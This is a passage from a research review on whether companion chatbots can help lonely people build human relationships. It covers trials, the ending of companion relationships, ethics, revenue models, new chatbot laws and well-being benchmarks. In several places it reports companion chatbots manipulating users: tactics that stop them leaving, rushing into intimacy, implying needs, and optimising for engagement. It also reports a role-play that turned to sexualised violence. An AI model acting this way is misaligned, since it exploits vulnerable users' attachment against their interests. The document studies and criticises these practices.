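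This is good evidence for the more structured prompts. But the study compared two chatbots, so it can't show whether the same people would have done just as well with a photo album. A more active chatbot could also get in the way. Woollaston and colleagues worry that software in a student group might dominate the discussion or settle disagreements so quickly that nobody learns to resolve them. They suggest that it prompt the group to hear from a quiet member, then intervene less as the members begin to keep the conversation going themselves.

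Voice assistants can connect users to other people directly by placing calls. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study led by Valerie Jones of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone were supposed to use an Amazon Echo for at least half an hour a day. They could greet it, play games or make calls. One man used it to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time.

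*AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reports that participants' average loneliness score fell from 1.85 to 1.65 over three months, about a third of a standard deviation. The median fall was 0.45 among people whose Echo had a screen and 0.15 among those with an audio-only version. Seeing relatives on the screen may explain the gap, though a screen also makes the device itself more entertaining.

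The device itself may have provided company. *Technological innovations to address social isolation and loneliness in older adults* describes an earlier study of 16 older adults by Jones and colleagues, in which friendly greetings to the Echo predicted a fall in loneliness over the first four weeks. Feeling less lonely after greeting a device is a benefit, but it is different from having more contact with other people. To separate the two, researchers would need to record how often people called their relatives and for how long.

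### Half an hour on an existing relationship

Chatbots can also help with users' existing relationships. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) studied 258 people who had a partner and a specific problem they wanted to address. The researchers randomly assigned 130 to chat with Amanda and 128 to a writing task. Both tasks took up to about half an hour, and participants answered the same questionnaires before, immediately after and two weeks later.

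Amanda ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its instructions were to act as a relationship therapist, reflect back what the person said, ask one question at a time and wait at least ten exchanges before giving advice. The writing task came from earlier research on married couples. People described a recent disagreement, then considered how a neutral outsider who wanted the best for everyone would view it. They also wrote about what might stop them from taking that view and how they could manage to take it over the next two weeks.

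Thirteen of the 14 measures improved in both groups, so the chatbot's effect is better judged by the difference between the groups' changes. The table compares scores before the session with scores two weeks later.

| Measure | Change with Amanda | Change with writing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication about the problem | 4.63 to 5.30 (+0.67) | 4.62 to 5.33 (+0.71) | −0.04 |
| Distress about the problem | 3.92 to 3.20 (−0.72) | 3.50 to 2.82 (−0.68) | −0.04 |
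| Relationship satisfaction | 15.89 to 16.46 (+0.57) | 16.58 to 16.95 (+0.37) | +0.20 |
| Individual well-being | 4.08 to 4.30 (+0.22) | 4.14 to 4.32 (+0.18) | +0.04 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Only one measure changed differently in the two groups. Right after the session, people who had used Amanda were less likely to say they withdrew when their partner raised a problem, but the gap was no longer significant two weeks later. If the 14 measures are independent, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

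The trial also can't show that either activity caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group that did neither. People had chosen a problem that was bothering them at the time, and many such problems ease within two weeks. Vowels and colleagues left out people who didn't finish their task, which tends to make both activities look more effective. They also heard from only one member of each couple.

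People liked Amanda, which, unlike an endless companion, offered a single session that ended with advice about talking to one's partner. They rated their working alliance with Amanda, meaning the sense of pursuing shared goals together, at 4.75 out of 6. But this rapport produced no clear advantage over answering a few questions in writing. If a developer can get the same benefit without giving users anything to become attached to, the chatbot could set the writing task and let users complete it on their own.

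Writing also avoids the risk that a chatbot will fail to follow up a worrying remark. In the transcripts, Amanda followed up only one of the three remarks that the researchers thought raised a safety concern. One of the two it missed came from a participant who felt like "just giving up".

### Endings

If a taper works, the user eventually stops using the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say no major companion platform has designed an experience for that moment. Existing endings tend to be abrupt. Replika's makers removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and users described their companions as "lobotomized". When the companion app Soulmate closed later that year, some users held digital funerals. Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat after a teenager's suicide. Several users called the ban "absolute hell", though Poonsiriwong and colleagues support it.

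To find out how people respond to such losses, the researchers used a language model to search 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums, then read about 800 posts closely. People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One person kept loading archived conversations and letters into a chatbot to bring a companion back, but it would malfunction and "die again". They knew the attempts were futile but felt unable to stop. People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

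People who had decided to leave their chatbot generally seemed to manage best. One person's companion had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out, and they left because they wanted to live that life offline. But choosing to leave could still hurt. A married man uninstalled an app because a role-play was taking up more and more of his time, and felt empty afterwards.

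These posts don't establish that control over the ending makes it easier, because people who choose to leave may already have friends to turn to, and people who recover quickly may never post. They do show that severe grief can follow abrupt removal, though not how often, and they give developers a reason to make clear whether a change is permanent.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues turned their findings into four design principles, each with mock-up screens. They drew the companion as a cloud because clouds form and disperse. They haven't tested the screens on users, and each design could go wrong.

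| Principle | What happens in the mock-up | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | After the user reaches out to a friend, the app invites them to end the relationship and reviews what they have achieved | The user learns that progress costs them the companion |
| Restoration | The app acknowledges the loss, lists skills the user has gained and suggests "a new story" | The new story is another companion |
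| Practice | The app labels role-play as fiction, keeps an exit button in view and asks afterwards how the user will apply it | The user gets attached to the fictional character anyway |
| Relatedness | The app reviews kind or brave things the user has done and suggests contacting a friend | The user has no friend to contact |

Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge the last problem, since some people turn to companions because human relationships feel out of reach. They also recommend phasing in changes and letting users export a record of the relationship. An exported record can help someone remember the companion, but it can also help them rebuild it. Some of the Reddit users had already moved their companions to other services by copying character descriptions and chat logs.

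The story a developer gives for why a companion relationship ends may also affect how users feel about it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Giving companions a fixed lifespan might only replace guilt with grief, as it did for children whose Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died of neglect. But some well-kept Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left without dying. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that a happy departure like this might be easier on users. However, a companion that leaves its user for someone else could feel like a rejection.

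Even if a chatbot ends a relationship gently, the user may just move to a different chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions talked to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week they began to see the two more similarly. The study measured perceptions and didn't take anyone's companion away, so it can't show how many people would replace one they had lost. But if a generic chatbot can come to seem like a companion after three conversations, a developer can't assume that people who use its app less also need chatbots less.

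### A trial of the whole taper

Introductions have the best evidence on human contact of all these designs, and it comes from the British Columbia trial. The deactivation trial also measured contact, but it tested a ban. The Amanda and Remini studies measured how people felt about someone they already knew, and the Echo study measured loneliness. None of these studies tested caps, break prompts or reminders. Performance-based fading for companion users and the four kinds of ending are still proposals.

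To test a full taper, researchers could recruit people who use a companion chatbot most days and want more human company, and randomly assign each to one of three versions of the same chatbot for twelve weeks. The first would be an ordinary companion. The second would also set homework and suggest people to contact, but would remain available throughout. The third would do everything the second did, but would gradually reduce its help and sessions by a rule like Owen's and finish with a planned ending. Comparing the first two versions would show whether the homework and suggestions worked, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adding the taper and planned ending. If the researchers could recruit more participants, a fourth group could taper on a fixed calendar.

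The main outcome should combine human contact with chatbot use. The researchers could count someone as a success if, six months after starting, they had at least two more conversations a week with other people than before and spent no more than half as much time with chatbots as before. The researchers would need to measure use across all services, as the deactivation study did, and ask some of the friends and colleagues how the conversations had gone. Separately, they would ask participants each week how distressed they felt at the thought of losing the chatbot.

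Some people would meet this standard without any special design, because they would get bored with the chatbot or make friends on their own. Suppose 10% of the ordinary group and 20% of the taper group did so. The researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a quarter dropped out, they would have to recruit about 270 per group, or roughly 800 in all. They should also try to follow up everyone they assigned, including people who quit using the chatbot in the first week, because leaving those people out could make the taper look better than it is.

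The trial would need to protect its participants more than most software studies do. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* raises the possibility that people who lose access to a chatbot when a study ends will grieve for it, and in this trial the loss would be part of the treatment. Participants should know this before they agree to take part. A clinician should contact anyone whose distress rises sharply, and participants should be able to pause the taper or get the chatbot back.

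If the taper group used chatbots less but saw no more of other people, the design would only have left them with less company. If the second group gained as much human contact as the third while using the chatbot as before, developers would not need to withdraw the chatbot to increase contact. The case for fading would then depend on whether it reduced distress and dependence.

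## Is a bridge the right goal for every user?

Owen wants to eat lunch with his colleagues, so a chatbot that helps him do it and then steps back suits him. Other users want something else. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a 43-year-old divorced father in Sweden who stopped looking for dates as soon as he met his Replika, whom they call Alice. He said she gave him all he needed "without the hassle that the human partner can bring". A bridge design would work against what he says he wants, so its developer would need a good reason to think he is missing something.

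### Being needed

One possible reason to make a bridge the goal comes from research on close relationships. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies more than 50 years of this research to chatbots and finds that bonds with them share some features of close relationships. The user and the chatbot influence each other and talk often about many things, and its replies can feel supportive. But a chatbot makes only superficial requests, such as asking how a climbing trip went, so the user gets none of the benefits of negotiating with a partner or making sacrifices for one. If Owen's sister asks him to mind her dog on the weekend he had planned to go climbing, they have to work out whose plans matter more, and he may stay at home for her sake.

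A 71-year-old Replika user, a retired social scientist, told Manoli and colleagues that he thought people grow less in a relationship without negotiation. He said of his companion, "Everything about her echoes everything from you." Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, add that people may socialise less if they can get the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining one.

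Making chatbots more demanding wouldn't solve the problem. Some users already feel needed. One woman backs up her companion's chats at least once a month because she sees it as her duty to a partner who can't do it. Companions that act jealous or hurt ask for more, and some of their users feel guilty. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that a companion never imply it has needs that the user must meet. A chatbot can't make anyone feel needed without ignoring this advice and asking for help it doesn't need.

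Lott and Hasselberger (2025) offer a philosophical explanation in *With Friends Like These*. They say that friends care about each other for the other's own sake, know and welcome this, and share part of their lives. They agree with the usual objection to AI friendship, that software doesn't care about its user, but they argue that the user can't care about the software in the right way either, because it has no good of its own. A dog can thrive or suffer whatever its owner wants from it, whereas rust is bad for a car only because people want to drive it. On their view, a chatbot is like the car, so the woman who backs up her companion's chats is looking after something she values but can't make its life go better.

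They conclude that the idea of a tool for fixing loneliness is misguided. Their point about friendship doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because a practice tool, like a telephone, can help Owen make a friend without being one. The argument also applies only to current systems and would need rethinking if later ones had interests of their own.

### Affection that goes one way

Defenders of AI relationships often accept that the care goes only one way, but deny that this makes the relationship worthless. Lott and Hasselberger discuss two such defenders. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets, which people love without expecting an equal relationship. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker describes "e-friendship" as one-directional affection for a particular robot. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) also finds support for unequal relationships in Epicurean thought, where the bond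 between a mentor and a student can have value, and in Confucian ethics, where the bond between a parent and a child can. Aristotle, however, requires goodwill on both sides.

These comparisons don't quite fit. Pets, students and children can all be better or worse off, so caring for them does some good to another being, but if Lott and Hasselberger are right, caring for Replika benefits no one else.

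A relationship can be worth keeping even if it isn't a friendship. We don't expect readers to give up novels because the characters can't love them back. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius says that companion chatbots can't be ideal friends but can be fun and useful, and can help some people talk better with their human friends. She would still call a world in which they replaced human relationships a dystopia. Munn and Weijers (2023) see no good objection in principle to friendship with an AI, though they acknowledge there may be practical reasons to worry if it becomes widespread. On either view, a lot depends on what the chatbot replaces.

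Many users say their chatbot doesn't replace human relationships. Nearly all of the 15 Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allow, but many rejected the idea that they had to choose between the two. One woman called Replika "more like a complement than a competition", though she didn't know which she would choose if a future partner forced her to pick one. A 25-year-old planned to keep both a human partner, for excitement and unpredictability, and an AI partner, for stability.

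A chatbot might never meet the definition of a bridge for someone who has close friends and also enjoys an hour with Replika, because their need for it might never fall. But that person isn't obviously worse off. A more suitable goal for them would be to keep up their human contact and be able to stop using the chatbot without much distress.

The interviews can't show how many users manage this, because everyone in the study used a chatbot for more than three hours a week and people were partly predicting what they would do in future. Even a single case, such as the father in Sweden, is hard to judge. He believed that romance was no longer realistic after his divorce, so Replika may not have kept him from a relationship. But he also complained that people come with "baggage", such as a pet he is allergic to, and a long time with Alice may have made him harder to please.

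### When human contact is hard to get

A chatbot can be more than a substitute for human company, even for someone who is mostly at home, though the usual argument for people who can't easily meet others is that a substitute is better than nothing. The woman who backs up her companion's chats has a chronic disability that limits how often she can leave home. She values Replika partly because it probably won't reject her, but it also helped her write a plan for going out, and she could text it if she needed help.

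She also had nightmares for several days after a role-play turned to sexualised violence and she couldn't change the subject. A substitute can be worse than nothing on some evenings, so the argument has to rest on how substitutes affect people overall.

There is little evidence that a chatbot can make up for a lack of human relationships. Chatbots briefly eased loneliness in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, but in the British Columbia trial, two weeks of talking to one eased it no more than keeping a journal did. Neither study recruited housebound older people, for whom a daily conversation might matter more. Berlinger et al. (2026) report that no longitudinal datasets on older adults' use of AI tools exist yet. Among Character.AI users, companionship with a chatbot did not detectably make up for having few close ties.

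The most striking evidence for chatbots as substitutes for human relationships is a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). They surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, 90% of whom reported loneliness. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study would have missed anyone who felt worse and quit in the first week, and it can't show what would have happened without the app. Still, those thirty reports are a good reason not to taper a suicidal user off a chatbot until a person is supporting them.

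Comparing a chatbot with no company may also be misleading. If a care provider buys a housebound man of 85 a chatbot and cancels his weekly visits from a volunteer, the chatbot has to be better than the visits to be worth having. But if nobody was going to visit him, being told that a visitor would have been better does him little good.

According to Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, behavioural experts generally agreed that AI could give very isolated people some support but shouldn't replace human company. That seems about right for people with few alternatives. The evidence supports letting them keep a companion for comfort, but not promising that it will make them less lonely over the following months. The chatbot should still make it easy to call a relative, and its developer shouldn't assume that isolation is permanent, since someone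 housebound with a broken hip in March may be able to go out by June.

### Practice partners for some, replacements for others

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles, the paper argues that people with close family and friends tend to use companions to supplement those relationships, perhaps by rehearsing a difficult conversation. People who are isolated or have little access to mental health support are more likely to use companions in place of human contact. As a result, they get less practice with other people and may gradually lose social skills, which the researchers call "social deskilling". If that makes friends harder to find, they have more reason to stay with the chatbot.

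The paper also uses a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. Suppose Owen stops going out, his app doesn't detect this, and no regulator requires it to. A colleague with a close family might use the same app under the same rules, but she would have another layer of protection, because her brother would ask why she had missed Sunday lunch.

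Surveys support the claim that isolated people use chatbots differently. In the Elon survey, the least sociable people turned to AI more often when lonely, but not to rehearse. Income and education may matter too. Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users had lower incomes than ChatGPT users (by 0.60 standard deviations) and less education (by 0.51), even though they were more than seven years older on average. The two groups were equally extraverted. But the researchers recruited partly through each product's online communities, so the gaps may reflect who joins those communities.

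The evidence for deskilling is weaker. The paper presents a framework built on existing research, and the longer studies of companion users have mostly measured loneliness, distress or social contact rather than skill. An average could also hide a growing divide. If a chatbot raised social connection by 0.2 standard deviations in the well-connected half of a trial and lowered it by the same amount in the isolated half, the average effect would be zero. The Princeton trial had too few vulnerable users to rule this out.

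If the argument is correct, isolated people who could have more human contact have the most to gain from a bridge design. But a bad design could widen the gap between them and better-connected people, because a suggestion to ring a friend is most useful to someone with plenty of friends. Introductions would help Owen more, as would practice tools such as Noora, which are aimed at people who struggle socially.

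In *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, Uğuz (2026) makes the more serious charge that companion apps may profit from emotional vulnerability. Children, grieving people and isolated people are more likely to become attached and to confide, which makes them ideal users. "Exploitation" may be a better word than discrimination, since the apps welcome these people. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) similarly argue that these products promise intimacy but rule out a truly reciprocal relationship.

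### Pushing adults to socialise

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A chatbot that kept steering the father in Sweden towards dating sites would be paternalistic, and dating might not be good for him.

Even people who favour the bridge idea disagree about how far to take it. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes a Stanford workshop, co-organised with Anthropic, for researchers, companies and civil society groups. A central theme was that companions should help people practise human connection rather than replace it. But participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and about when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

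Much depends on how strongly the product steers users towards other people. Owen can ignore or switch off a suggestion to ring his sister, but he can't ignore a cap on his sessions. A developer could answer the objection by capping sessions only for users who give informed consent. Owen might still agree to a taper in January and want to keep the chatbot in March. One solution is to let him cancel the taper after a week's wait, provided he accepted that rule at the start. The wait would stop him from giving up after one bad lunch, but he wouldn't be trapped in a programme he no longer wants.

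Asking for consent at sign-up would also miss people who drift into dependence through routine requests, as Shi and colleagues describe, and never make a decision about companionship. The developer would have to ask again once the conversations became personal.

Developers also can't tell users much about the risks. According to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from a state commission in Virginia, there is little evidence yet of general causal links between chatbots' design features and emotional or relational harm. Without better estimates from researchers, users can hardly weigh these risks, but the uncertainty also makes it harder to justify overriding an adult who has decided to accept them.

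Another reply to the charge of paternalism is that users' preferences aren't entirely their own, since trials have found that using a chatbot can increase people's interest in AI companionship. Companions without a bridge design also influence users. Chen and Hiniker found that companions quickly started romances or intensified existing relationships, and they conclude that companions are designed to retain users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the concern that companions could unduly limit independent decision-making, for example by creating emotional dependence.

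But bridge designs and friends shape preferences too. If a preference didn't count because something had shaped it, Owen's new liking for the staff table wouldn't count either. A better test is whether people would accept the influence if they understood how it worked. Most would probably object to a character that hints at one more thing whenever they say goodbye, but accept a prompt that openly encourages them to ring someone. The father in Sweden might understand how Replika has changed his expectations and still prefer it to dating, in which case its developer should not try to change his mind. Developers should therefore remove manipulative tactics for all adults, but let each adult decide whether to use a bridge.

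### Children

The father in Sweden has been married and knows something about what he is giving up. A 13-year-old who prefers a chatbot to classmates has much less experience to base that choice on. Tiberius is particularly worried about young people for this reason. They are still learning how relationships work, and a flattering chatbot they can switch off at any time doesn't prepare them for friendship with people.

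Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026) describes a similar argument in *The Lancet Child and Adolescent Health*. Researchers at Arizona State University suggest that asking chatbots for advice on friendships, family conflict and romance could change how teenagers learn to handle relationships. They drew on surveys and a youth advisory board of high school students, but their article is a commentary and does not measure whether teenagers' skills have declined.

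Teenagers may also learn distorted ideas about healthy relationships from companions that rush into intimacy and resist break-ups. Chen and Hiniker raise this concern about young adults, so the risk isn't limited to teenagers.

The objection that this is paternalistic is weaker for children, because adults already make many decisions for them. Most children also see others their age at school every day, so a substitute for their company is harder to justify. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s included a two-hour daily cap as well as the ban on open-ended chat. The distress that followed was a reason to phase the changes in carefully and offer help, but not to abandon them. Similar distress among adults would have been a stronger reason to let them choose.

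Some children have a good reason to talk to a chatbot. The Stanford report lists safe spaces for exploring one's identity among the possible benefits of companions. A gay 15-year-old with hostile parents might have nobody he can safely practise coming out with. A practice tool could help him rehearse telling a friend or a school counsellor, without acting as his boyfriend or encouraging him to keep chatting all evening. Requiring parental permission might protect many children his age, but it could out him to the people he most fears telling.

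## Do business models and laws favour chatbots that users outgrow?

A tool that helps a 15-year-old rehearse coming out to a friend has worked if he tells the friend and stops needing it. If he pays by the month, the company then loses a customer. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 may stop the company from offering him the tool.

### What a company earns from a user who leaves

Suppose a companion app keeps its average user for 18 months, at 30 hours a month, while a bridge app's average user leaves after three months, having used it for 20 hours in the first month, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. Either company could charge $15 a month or show advertisements that earn 10 cents per hour of use.

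Alternatively, a health service could pay $40 for each person who enrols and another $200 for each success. A success might be anyone who, after six months, spends more time with other people and has at least halved their chatbot use. Suppose 20% of the bridge's users and 10% of the companion's meet that standard. All these figures are invented.

| Source of revenue | Companion, per user | Bridge, per user |
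|---|---|---|
| Subscription | 18 × $15 = $270 | 3 × $15 = $45 |
| Advertising | 540 hours × $0.10 = $54 | 35 hours × $0.10 = $3.50 |
| Payment for outcomes | $40 + 10% of $200 = $60 | $40 + 20% of $200 = $80 |

The companion brings in six times as much as the bridge from subscriptions and about 15 times as much from advertising. Advertising revenue drops as soon as Owen talks less. With a subscription, he still pays $15 if he cuts down to one session a week, and he costs less to serve. A subscription company can therefore afford to suggest breaks, but it loses that revenue when he no longer needs the app and cancels.

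Some businesses profit from customers who outgrow them. A driving school charges for lessons, expects its pupils to pass and then finds new pupils. A bridge app could likewise sell a twelve-week course at a fixed price, though it would have to keep paying to attract new customers.

Payment for outcomes reverses the ranking, but $80 is still far less than the $270 a companion earns from subscriptions. To match that, the health service would have to pay $1,150 for each success instead of $200. It would then spend $270 on each person enrolled, or $1,350 per success. Since half of the people who succeed would have met the standard with an ordinary companion, each additional success would cost $2,700.

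Outcome payments also create problems. The company could recruit sociable newcomers who were about to make friends anyway, or encourage users to report conversations that never happened. Other payers may not want what the user wants. An employer might pay for lower staff turnover, and Owen might not want his employer to know he is lonely. A school might pay for better attendance, which can improve even if a pupil still eats lunch alone.

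Real companies face the same conflict. Chen and Hiniker point out that companion companies profit when users invest in the relationship, and compare these companies with other businesses that make money from people's desire for relationships, such as dating apps. Match Group, a dating company, sent people teasers such as "someone likes you" to bring them back or sell them a subscription. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and makes subscriptions easier to cancel. The order addresses the deception, but a dating company still loses subscribers who find partners.

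Knox and colleagues suggest that commercial incentives and optimising for the wrong targets can produce harmful companions. They cite XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. They also distinguish between what people want now and what they want for themselves, as when someone craves a cigarette but also wants to quit. Hours of use measure only what people want now. The proposed links between incentives and harm are hypotheses, and incentives don't fully determine a design, since the companion app Flourish didn't use the tactics its rivals used when users said goodbye.

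### What companies have done

Some companies have told their models to do part of what a bridge chatbot would do. In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The passage directs models to support people's connections with others and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

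A model that followed either document might keep Owen company on a bad evening and mention his sister, but neither document sets a goal that he should need the model less by spring. In August 2025, OpenAI also began showing break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. Such measures cost little for a company that sells subscriptions to a general assistant, because most customers pay for help with other things, but they would cost more for a company that sells the relationship itself.

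Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after lawsuits from families. It still let them make stories and videos with its characters. The change limited teenagers' reliance on one product but did nothing to lead them to other people.

A company that acts alone also risks losing users to competitors, but a law can prevent this by binding every company. This may help explain why OpenAI supported Adam's Law, California's new law on companion chatbots and children. OpenAI's stated reason was that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

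### Duties to protect users and duties to support relationships

As of December 2026, California, New York and China have laws on companion chatbots in force, and California and New York have passed further laws for minors that start in 2027. Most of the duties concern crises, disclosure and time limits.

| Law | Starts | Crises | Disclosure and breaks | Relationships with other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
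| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Detect suicidal statements and refer users to crisis services | Notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | No duty |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Protocol against suicide content, with referrals | Notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person; break reminders every three hours for known minors | No duty |
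| China, Interim Measures | July 2026 | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Notice that the service is AI; reminders after every two hours of use | No designing services to replace real social interaction, and no damaging real relationships |
| New York, Article 48 (minors) | January 2027 | No promoting suicide or self-harm | No suggesting that the chatbot is human or alive | No encouraging self-isolation |
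| California, Adam's Law (minors) | Mostly July 2027 | Referrals, plus an alert to a parent or direct access to a crisis line | Repeated AI notices; default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day | No encouraging reliance for emotional support |

The American laws now in force do little to limit how long adults talk to a chatbot. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires break reminders only for users the company knows are minors, so Owen could talk to his chatbot for five hours a night without one. In New York, he would get a notice after three hours, but it would only have to tell him that he wasn't talking to a human, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* gives 5 November 2025 as the date New York's rules took effect.

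An earlier version of California's SB 243 required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, according to a California Assembly analysis. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill. The law as passed doesn't include this requirement, but people harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

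China's rules are the only ones of the five that directly address adults replacing human relationships with chatbots. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes bans on catering to users excessively, inducing dependence and damaging their real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, which rules out the tactics many companion apps use to keep users from leaving. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

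It may be hard to show that a company designed its product to replace social interaction. The safety assessment must cover how long people use the service, but Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no measure of how often they see friends. The fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). In the invented example, a company would recover that sum by keeping about 134 subscribers for 18 months instead of three. A much stronger threat is that the authorities can order a company to stop providing the service.

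Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded values and procedural defence"), compared a draft of the Chinese rules with the first New York and California laws. Xin concludes that the American approach leaves the relationship to the user's judgement and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their social ties. This comparison fits adults well, but the two newer American laws regulate the relationship itself when the user is a child.

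Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against a long list of chatbot behaviours, including claiming a special understanding of a child, simulating romantic interest, suggesting that the child needs to return often, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Memory and push notifications are off by default, and only a parent can change those settings or the time limits.

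The law also limits what a company can earn from a child's conversations. According to the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), it bans companies from selling personal information a chatbot gathers from children and from using what they reveal in chat to target advertising at them. But a company may still show advertisements based on a product interest the child expresses in that session, so each extra session can bring in money, up to the daily limit.

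These rules may apply to adults too. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. If the company behind Owen's app chose the second option, he would have a two-hour daily limit until it knew he was an adult. SB 243's specific duties towards minors end on 1 January 2027 and most of the new ones start on 1 July, which seems to leave a gap.

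Outside emergencies, none of these laws requires a chatbot to help users spend time with other people. A chatbot that never mentions the user's friends could comply with the American laws. The Chinese rules come closer because they require chatbots to avoid damaging users' friendships, but they don't require chatbots to help users make friends.

### When a safety rule blocks practice

The laws for minors could also prevent some useful rehearsal of conversations. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to almost any generative AI system that holds an adaptive conversation, whether or not anyone uses it for companionship. For minors, it bars output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human character. If read literally, this rule would stop a practice tool from playing the friend the 15-year-old wants to come out to.

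It also bars the chatbot from implying a professional relationship with a minor, which could rule out acting as a coach. The chatbot can't use personal information learned in an earlier session either, so the tool couldn't ask him the next day how the conversation had gone. Chatbots that only provide "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance" are exempt, but rehearsing a conversation with a friend probably doesn't qualify.

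LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the governor has signed the law. The state's attorney general can issue rules on how to apply it, which could clarify whether it covers clearly labelled role-play. Without that clarification, a cautious company may exclude minors, since each violation can cost up to $25,000.

California's law leaves more room for practice. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so it might not cover a narrow tool without memory. If it did, a teenager could still use the tool for an hour at a time without linking his account to a parent's. But if he wanted to rehearse asking someone out, the chatbot might not be able to play a person who says yes, because the law bans simulated romantic interest.

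In California, chatbots covered by Adam's Law may not attempt to treat a child's mental health unless they are regulated medical devices. This could be another obstacle for a tool that guides an anxious teenager through exposure exercises. The rule makes sense for a companion app that poses as a therapist, but it also makes a careful treatment more expensive to build, and a small developer may decide not to build one.

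In China, the boy could use a service covered by the rules only in a special mode for minors. His parents could receive safety alerts and see summaries of his use, which might out him. The rules exclude education services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so a plain rehearsal tool might avoid these requirements. The same exclusion may give practice tools for adults a legal advantage over companions.

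California also exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational settings and employers that provide one only for their staff at work. The education exemption doesn't cover high schools. Colleges and employers are the organisations best placed to introduce people to each other, and they don't depend on monthly subscriptions.

### Scoring replies

Adam's Law requires companies to assess a new chatbot's risks to children before releasing it and to cite the public benchmarks they consulted. A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Benchmarks of companionship behaviour usually send a model messages that a lonely or attached user might write, then grade the replies.

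INTIMA, which researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025, tests chatbots with 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours. It sorts replies into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries and those that do neither. If a user writes, "You're the only one who gets me," a chatbot that says it will always be there for them reinforces companionship, while one that says it is software and can't replace a friend maintains a boundary. The researchers tested Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4, and all four reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

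HumaneBench, also from 2025, tests whether models protect users' well-being, including their relationships and their ability to decide for themselves. It tests each model with its default settings, with instructions to put well-being first and with instructions to disregard it. The models did better when told to put well-being first, but most behaved harmfully when told to disregard it. A good score for a model therefore doesn't guarantee a good score for a companion character built on it.

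Companies have since replaced the models in both tests, so these results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use in December 2026. Newer tests of this kind would still score only the replies, not what users do afterwards. A chatbot could get full marks for suggesting every evening that Owen ring his sister, even if he never rings her. If its reminders annoyed him, he might move to a more flattering app. Another chatbot might get a low score for playing a warm, talkative colleague, although that rehearsal got him to the staff table.

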